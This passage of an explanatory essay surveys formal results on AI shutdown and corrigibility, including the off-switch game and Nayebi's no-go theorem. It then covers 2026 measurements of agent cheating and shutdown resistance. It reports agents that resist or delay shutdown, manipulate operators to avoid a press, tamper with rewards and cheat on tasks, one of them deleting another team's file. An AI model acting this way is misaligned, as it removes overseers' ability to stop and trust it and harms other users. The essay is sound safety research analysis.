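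Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if there were no more of them. Q-learning already has this property because it updates its estimates using the action with the highest estimated value at the next step, whatever the agent then does. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes, even when that action is forced, so the agent learns to avoid states where it is interrupted. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates instead use an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

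The proof for both algorithms assumes a finite world with no traps, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep exploring, so it can't obey every interruption. On one permitted schedule, it obeys with probability 1 − c′/log t at step t. With c′ = 1, it ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c′ reduces this share but also limits how much the agent can explore.

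Orseau and Armstrong also construct a safely interruptible agent that becomes optimal, on average over time, in every computable deterministic environment. It explores by acting at random for increasingly long stretches, so an operator would need to interrupt it before it reached anything like Hell. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers systems with several learners, where interruptions may change the joint policy they learn.

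A safely interruptible agent, much like an indifferent one, has no incentive to keep its stop mechanism working. It plans as if no more interruptions were coming, so it won't try to prevent them by cutting the cable that carries the stop signal. But if the cable lies across its shortest route, the agent has no reason to go around it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot is designed to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can carry out an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

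If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, because the robot acts when U is positive and avoids the loss when U is negative. Being switched off is useful to the robot only because the human's decision depends on U. The robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed to a random trigger such as lightning.

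Now let the human make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

$$q(1-e) - (1-q)e = q - e,$$

and acting at once is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Waiting is better than acting only if e is below 1 − q. (If q is below one half, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting beats that only if e is below q.)

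At q = 0.9, the robot defers to a human who errs less than 10% of the time. Acting is worth 0.8, while waiting is worth 0.85 if the human's error rate is 5%. If the error rate is 20%, waiting is worth only 0.7, so the robot bypasses the human. At q = 0.99 it tolerates only error rates below 1%, and a robot that is certain of U tolerates no errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

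Because q is the robot's own estimate, the robot is least willing to defer when it is confidently wrong, which is when the designer most needs the switch. Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time, but the robot believes the figure is 99%. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.55 and acting is worth 0.2, but the robot still acts.

For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

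$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if those decisions did not depend on U.

A designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The model also assumes the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

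The effect of human error is harder to predict when there is more than one agent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, an agent asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

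In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human rational and gives both players the same payoff. Even so, the best joint strategy may require the agent to bypass the human.

In the first example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

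| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal strategy.

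If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would run it only in the two good cases, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or if the agent can send her its whole observation. If the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, the agent never needs to defer.

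It would seem to follow that a better informed human gets more deference. Their second example shows that this is false. There are now three versions and two types of code, again all equally likely:

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best strategy is for the assistant always to wait and for the human to agree only on version 2.0, for a payoff of 6/6 = 1. If she sees the whole number and the assistant still always waits, she should agree on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for a payoff of 7/6. But the assistant can do better by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, which avoids the loss of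 5, and the payoff is 8/6.

This happens because the human can learn from the assistant's choice to wait. If the assistant waits only with type B, the human can infer the type when it waits. Allowing a few explicit messages doesn't necessarily help. Garber and colleagues construct games where adding one possible message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. The effect of better information on deference can also occur when the human ignores the assistant's choice to wait, so it doesn't depend entirely on this implicit signalling.

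In all these games, the human benefits when the assistant acts without asking for her approval, because it is assumed to share her goals. A designer watching from outside can't rely on that assumption. An assistant with the wrong goals might also act without asking, so the designer can't tell from this behavior whether the assistant shares the human's goals.

### From preferences to the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent need not have a numerical utility function to care about its button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first of Thornley's theorems. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions:

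- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

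An agent will then reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. For an agent that prefers no press, if interfering lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, the third assumption is enough to make interfering the better option. Thornley's other theorems concern agents that will give up something they value to influence the button, and show that more patient agents will give up more.

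Making the agent indifferent between the two futures is a fragile solution. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 5 coins and a long run with 10. Since it prefers 6 coins to 5 in a short run, by transitivity it must also prefer the short run with 6 coins to the long run with 10, so one extra coin gives it a reason to press the button.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the theorem but argues that it is little evidence of whether an agent would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is likely. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so the agent may expect a better future if the shutdown button is pressed. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also violate the sixth assumption,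 because ignoring a request would matter to it in itself.

Both replies are fair, but each depends on something the designer has to supply. In the off-switch game, a shutdown request works as evidence only if the agent is unsure enough of its own judgement, compared with how often the human errs. The second reply depends on the agent already having the respect for human wishes that the designer is trying to give it. Thorstad's model also starts with the human's request, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts earlier to prevent the request.

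Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. In the simplest case, with nine other states where the agent could stay forever and every arrangement of rewards equally likely, it would choose shutdown only one time in ten. As with Wolpert's theorems, the conclusion depends on treating every arrangement as equally likely, and Thorstad argues that trained agents generalise too well for that assumption to be plausible.

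Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so the argument with the extra coin no longer works. Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents in gridworlds to choose each possible length equally often and to collect as many coins as they can within it. Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100, such an agent collects 50.5 on average, and the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. The agent also interferes with its own shutdown. When it can delay shutdown by pressing a button, it does so in half its runs.

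### A no-go theorem with a tampering action

Nayebi offers a theorem that is meant to rule out every ordinary reward function. It covers finite POMDPs with a discount factor between 0 and 1 and three special features:

- A shutdown action leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever.
- A tampering action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant that is more than twice the highest genuine reward.
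- In some catastrophic states, which people want to avoid, every action has a positive reward.

According to the theorem, no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements throughout this class if the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. According to its proof, the agent won't choose shutdown when continuing is worth more than 0, will tamper whenever it can, and in some worlds will enter a catastrophic state to reach a larger reward.

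Removing the tampering action makes it easier to see which assumption matters most. Nothing in the model represents a person pressing a button, so an agent that doesn't choose shutdown hasn't disobeyed anyone. If we add a button that lights up when someone presses it, the designer can set a reward of −1 for every action except shutdown while the light is on. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth −10 and shutting down is worth 0, so the agent obeys. The third assumption rules this out in catastrophic states, but only by stipulating that the designer's reward function is bad there. The zero reward after shutdown is a more serious problem, because it gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, just as a low c does in the three-step model.

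Suppose the environment has the tampering action but no catastrophic states. If the highest genuine reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, honest behaviour has a discounted return of at most 10 and tampering has one of more than 20, so the agent abandons its task and violates the fifth requirement. The impossibility result therefore depends mostly on the tampering action. The third part of the proof even conflicts with that action, because the tempting reward behind the catastrophic state is only half of what the agent could get by tampering.

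The tampering argument assumes that the agent receives the inflated reward on the same step as it tampers. If the inflated reward starts one step later, a designer who can recognise the action can penalise it. With an inflated reward of 2.1, tampering would be worth 18.9 from the next step on, so a single penalty of 20 would make it worse than shutting down. The argument also assumes that the agent values the future by the reward signal it will receive. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would gain nothing from changing the signal.

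### Five utilities in one sum

Nayebi's way around the theorem is to replace the single reward with five utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises

$$\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,$$

where each weight is larger than the next by enough that no gain lower down can compensate for a failure higher up. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible side effect counts as −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then earns at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 even if everything else goes wrong, while acting without approval earns at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

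Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the partially observable off-switch game, every optimal agent waits, tells the truth and causes as little impact as possible, whatever the human knows and however often she errs. Waiting can lower the payoff: in the earlier example with q = 0.9 and a 20% error rate, the agent would get 0.7 instead of 0.8. Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result, because a human who approves everything will approve harmful actions.

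But a weighted sum of five utilities is a single number, which the no-go theorem is supposed to rule out, so splitting the reward into five parts can't be why the theorem doesn't apply. The one-step game has no tampering action, and the designer rewards the agent directly for waiting. If we put the tampering action back and let the game continue, the problem returns. With the weights above, honest behaviour earns at most 12 a step, and tampering would earn more than 24. Keeping the five utilities separate would help only if the agent couldn't tamper with them.

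Even without tampering, the reward for waiting can lead an agent to act without approval when it plans over many steps. Suppose the human would switch the agent off for good if it asked now, but would approve all its later requests. Let γ be 0.9, let the task be worth nothing, and let all five utilities be 0 after shutdown. Asking earns 7 + 4 = 11 once. Acting without approval earns −7 + 4 = −3 now and 11 on every later step, for a discounted total of 96. The agent therefore skips this request so that it can collect the rewards for later ones.

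Nayebi's theorem for many steps excludes such cases by requiring the gain from behaving well now to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't achieve this once γ reaches 1/2. In fact, the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives little weight to later steps. Avoiding a side effect now gains at most α₄, while the proof allows for later differences of more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), because the other three safety weights are all larger than α₄. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but the same cap on every step also limits what the agent can gain now, so it can't help once γ reaches 1/2. The theorem also assumes that every new agent inherits the five utilities unchanged, since Nayebi's undecidability result applies to agents that an attacker may have modified.

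Changing the zero reward after shutdown has a larger effect. If the agent still receives 11 a step once it is off, asking is worth 110 and acting without approval is still worth 96, so it asks. It would ask even if the task's reward were 1 a step, since acting without approval would then be worth 106. At γ = 0.99, however, asking is worth 1,100 and acting without approval 1,186. The right reward after shutdown again depends on how much the agent expects to gain by continuing, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

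## What makes a toy impossibility result informative

Someone who wanted to prove AI systems safe once asked on an online forum for impossibility results that could guide the work. They had found mostly theorems from computability theory, many too general to be of much use. For example, even if no method can verify every mathematical proof, which restricted systems can be verified remains an open question. They therefore also wanted toy-environment results that don't simply follow from the general theorems.

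Brcic and Yampolskiy describe impossibility results as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers. Rice's theorem is a good warning against promising a checker for all programs, but it gives little guidance about which programs to write. The toy results differ widely in how much guidance they give, and four tests help find the useful ones.

### Four tests

A designer should be able to inspect the counterexample and look for something like it in the real system. After reading about Heaven or Hell, a designer can go through a building and list the unmarked choices that nobody can undo. The counterexample in the proof of Rice's theorem is also a short program, but no developer would have a reason to write it.

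The result should also show which assumption to change, and ideally prove that changing it is enough. A recent theorem from game theory does this well, although it has nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider an AI that advises a defender and an attacker, who play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They make three demands:

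- The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it does not let the attacker compute his.
- Both sides receive the same advice, because the AI can't tell them apart.

No AI can meet all three demands. In almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. But an AI can meet any two of the demands by advising the defender in private, advising both sides openly, or saying nothing. A designer can therefore see what must be given up to meet each demand. The proof that any two are compatible assumes that the attacker can't work out his strategy without help, which depends on an unproven conjecture about computational complexity.

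A numerical result is also useful because the designer can compare the loss with what it would take to avoid it. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one of them. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get 1/2 each. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If it tells both players, her payoff stays at 1/2. The AI's inability to tell the players apart therefore lowers her expected payoff by a quarter of the treasure.

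The last test is whether the result adds anything to a general theorem. Melo and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary AI models is Rice's theorem with "aligned" as the property, so a designer who knows Rice's theorem learns little from it. But some corollaries are informative. The undecidability of planning in POMDPs follows from an older theorem about automata, and it gives a designer a reason to propose a particular controller and check it instead of looking for an algorithm that always finds the best one.

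### The results compared

The table applies these tests to Rice's theorem and to results on each of the other subjects covered so far.

| Result | Counterexample | Change that helps | Number | More than a corollary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A program with an unrelated computation on its first line | Restrict the programs, or allow "don't know" | None | It is itself the general theorem |
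| No finite PAC bound together with sublinear expected regret | Two slot machines | Require low regret with high probability, not on average | None | Yes |
| Heaven or Hell | Two unmarked buttons | Resets, or a mentor | Half the available reward | Yes |
| No PAC guarantee for "never reach q" | A corridor with two exits | A deadline, or a known smallest probability | 2.3 million samples if a door opens one time in a million | Yes |
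| No protection against arbitrary false rewards | A world and its twin with reversed rewards | Enough readings from other states | Half the worst agent's regret | Yes, though close to no free lunch |
| No Markov reward for "use different arms" | Two rooms and two arms | Record which arm was used last | A margin that a linear program can compute | Yes |
| Almost every proxy is hackable | Three rooms to clean | A finite list of policies, for some proxies | None | Yes |
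| Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the reward | A fork in the road | An assumption about how people plan | A loss of 1/2 at the fork | Partly, since the loss bound reuses the false-reward theorem |
| No fixed shutdown payoff works for every trick | Three steps and a button | A payoff that follows the value of continuing, though other requirements then fail | Thresholds of 7.75 and 10.25 in the example | Yes |
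| Nayebi's no-go theorem for a single reward | A class of worlds with a built-in tampering action | Not the one the paper proposes | None that a designer could use | Yes |

The result about "never reach q" is the most informative. Its counterexample is small enough for the designer to sketch by hand, and there are two proven ways to avoid the impossibility. The number of samples needed depends on a probability that the designer doesn't know, but the formula at least shows what they would have to find out.

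Nayebi's no-go theorem is not very informative, even though it is not a corollary of another theorem. A designer who followed the paper's advice and split the reward into five utilities would change the wrong assumption, because the tampering action causes most of the problem.

The theorem about proxies passes three of the tests but gives no number, so the designer needs a separate bound on how much could be lost if two policies are ranked in the wrong order.

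A number can also give false confidence. Marklund and colleagues' bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain depends on a probability that nobody knows for a real system, and changing that probability can change the bound a millionfold.

### From small worlds to large ones

Results from worlds with two or three states matter for real systems because impossibility carries over from a small class of environments to a larger one. Let L(π, M) be the loss of agent π in environment M. If every member of the class 𝓜 also belongs to the class 𝓝, then

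$$\min_{\pi}\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}} L(\pi,M)\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\max_{M\in\mathcal{N}} L(\pi,M).$$

Adding environments never lowers the smallest worst-case loss, but a success in 𝓜 may not carry over to a larger class. An agent that always presses button 1 performs perfectly if the class contains only the world where that button leads to Heaven, but its worst-case loss is the maximum possible once the class includes the other world.

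This also explains why Rice's theorem gives so little guidance. It concerns the class of all programs, so there is no larger class for its impossibility to extend to, and checkers may exist for many smaller classes. The two-button theorem concerns a class of only two worlds, so it applies to every class that contains both.

Extending the result from a two-button world to a warehouse takes one more step. Suppose two warehouses are identical except for what lies behind a pair of unmarked doors. We could use an agent that did well in both to solve Heaven or Hell, by running it in a simulated warehouse and pressing the button that matches the door it chooses. No agent can solve Heaven or Hell, so no agent does well in both warehouses. If the agent has only a 5% chance of ever having to choose a door, the unavoidable loss is 5% of what it would be if the choice were certain.

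The argument assumes that nothing else in the warehouse indicates the right door, but larger worlds often contain clues. Suppose each door has a sign, and the signs point to the right door 90% of the time. An agent that follows them loses 10% of the reward on average instead of 50%. With three independent, equally reliable clues, an agent that follows the majority loses 2.8%. Moving from a toy to the real world usually brings both a larger class, which makes the agent's problem harder, and richer observations, which make it easier.

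The designer may also know which environment the agent will be in. Someone with a floor plan can program the robot to take the right door, which makes Heaven or Hell irrelevant. But this knowledge doesn't help against the theorem about proxies, which holds separately in every finite MDP. Almost every proxy is hackable even if the designer knows the building perfectly.

Other theorems show only that a problem exists in some environment. No Markov reward can express "use different arms" in the two-room patrol, but this proves nothing about a building where the robot's state includes a wear gauge for each arm. A designer can express the rule about always keeping a way back in any one known building, but no single reward expresses it in all of them.

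### Rare cases, strict definitions and the meaning of "safe"

A worst-case theorem can matter even if, as critics often object, the worst case almost never happens. A designer who is 99% sure that button 1 leads to Heaven can have a robot press it and expect to lose only 1% of the reward. But if a thousand robots do this in a thousand different buildings, about ten of them will end up in Hell for good. That is acceptable if Hell is a locked storeroom, but not if it is a fatal accident. The designer also needs evidence for the 99%, and it can't come from trying the buttons in the building where the robot will be used.

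The rarity of harmful cases is less reassuring when the agent searches for exactly those cases. In Fluri and colleagues' chatbot example, the harmful answer with emoji made up 0.1% of the training data, and the trained policy gave it every time. The objection is much stronger against arguments that treat every possible arrangement of rewards as equally likely, because designers and training methods don't produce rewards at random.

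Some definitions of safety may be so strict that failing them hardly matters. A way to test this is to loosen the definition and see whether the impossibility still holds. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that may lose up to 49% of the reward still can't meet the requirement in both worlds. The result about "never reach q" holds for every permitted error below one half. But if a designer of proxies can accept a loss of 0.2 out of a possible 10, many hackable proxies are good enough.

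Mattsson and colleagues' theorem is harder to judge by this standard. Their requirement for harmlessness is very weak, since the attacker has to lack the information he needs in only one game, but their requirement for helpfulness is strict, since the defender must get a perfect strategy in every game. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from this model whether giving up a little helpfulness would make the advice completely harmless.

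A more basic worry is that the formal requirement may not match what people mean by "safe". A reply to the forum question suggested that existing theorems might have little to do with the real world because nobody has yet formalised what needs proving. For example, Soares and colleagues require that an agent never try to cause a press of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops this requirement, because an agent that encourages people to stop it before a catastrophe is doing nothing wrong. Thorstad also asks for good behaviour only where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, so an agent that resists shutdown during harmless work would fail the original test but could still pass Thorstad's.

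Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. An agent may have several goals, including some that a catastrophe would ruin, such as human welfare. Concluding that it would resist shutdown even then requires assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight each has. It is reasonable to ask for those assumptions, but the original requirement also has a purpose, because an agent that tricks people into switching it off is hard to use, and a designer may not want it to learn how to trick people.

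### What measured rates can show

None of these theorems predicts how often a trained agent will misbehave. Measuring that requires tests, and several groups published results in 2026. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

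The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The theorem about proxies implies that almost every proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order, while the tracker measures how often agents adopt one of those policies in these scenarios, so the low rate doesn't refute the theorem. The high rate doesn't confirm it either, because Gemini 3.8 Flash may simply be a poor agent. But the gap between the two rates does show that the 25 scenarios don't force a high rate on every agent, since one model nearly always avoids cheating in them.

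A rate of 0.8% can still be too high. If it held in practice, a company that ran a thousand similar tasks would expect about eight cases of cheating, and its chance of having none would be about 0.03%.

A toy result may not hold in practice, because cheating rates depend heavily on the agent's surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six models and about 20,000 agents, on agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents alone could therefore give a very misleading estimate of how often they would cheat in a team.

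Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that evaluators usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The US standards agency NIST warns that its figures include only the cases its detection tool found, and that the tool may have missed some. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to Gray Swan's scenarios.

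### Stopping when told to

Shutdown tests allow a closer comparison with theory. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and tests whether the agent stops. It covers seven models on 150 software tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each, or 63,000 trials in total. The agents could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The agents failed to stop in 0 to 11.7% of trials, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

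In a separate set of trials, the agents could not check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid forged requests in files that the agents read while working, and the right response to these was to carry on. If a genuine request and a forged one looked exactly alike, they would form an indistinguishable pair. An agent would then stop equally often for both, so its rate of failing to stop for genuine requests and its rate of stopping for forged ones would add up to 100%. The table gives these rates and their sums for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

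| Model | Ignored a genuine request | Obeyed a forged one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 15.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 3.1% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 15.6% | 22.3% |

All the sums are below 100%, so the agents could partly tell the two kinds of request apart, perhaps by where the text appeared. The comparison is rough, because there were only 32 forged requests per model and they all used the same wording. Measured rates can show that a particular situation is not an indistinguishable pair, but they can't refute the theorem about such pairs, which is true whatever agents do.

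When an agent can't tell two worlds apart, the usual remedy is to add an observation that differs between them, such as a signature. With the signature check, Kimi's failure rate on genuine requests in these tasks fell from 29.1% to 3.9% and Fable's from 23.0% to zero, but DeepSeek's rose from 6.7% to 8.5%. The agents also received extra instructions and an explicit option to stop, so the signature may not account for all of the improvement.

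Missing information doesn't explain every failure. In the recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of failures came after the agent had confirmed the signature. In one trial, Kimi verified a request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. This resembles an agent that values continuing more than shutting down, as in Soares and colleagues' model, but the reasons language models give for their actions may not be the real ones.

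Four of the models never failed in the developer sessions, in 3,000 trials each. If the trials were independent, one could be 95% confident that each model's true failure rate is below 0.1%. But the trials came from only 50 sessions. If a trial's outcome depends entirely on its session, the same evidence shows only that each model would fail in fewer than about 6% of sessions.

Clearer instructions can also change the result. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved maths problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three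 leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that one study of one harmless task is little evidence about behaviour in a catastrophe.

Biyani and colleagues point out a limit of their method that matters more for the theorems. Their tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The agent in the three-step model manipulates its operator in this way when the shutdown payoff is too low, by hiding a fault to make a press less likely.
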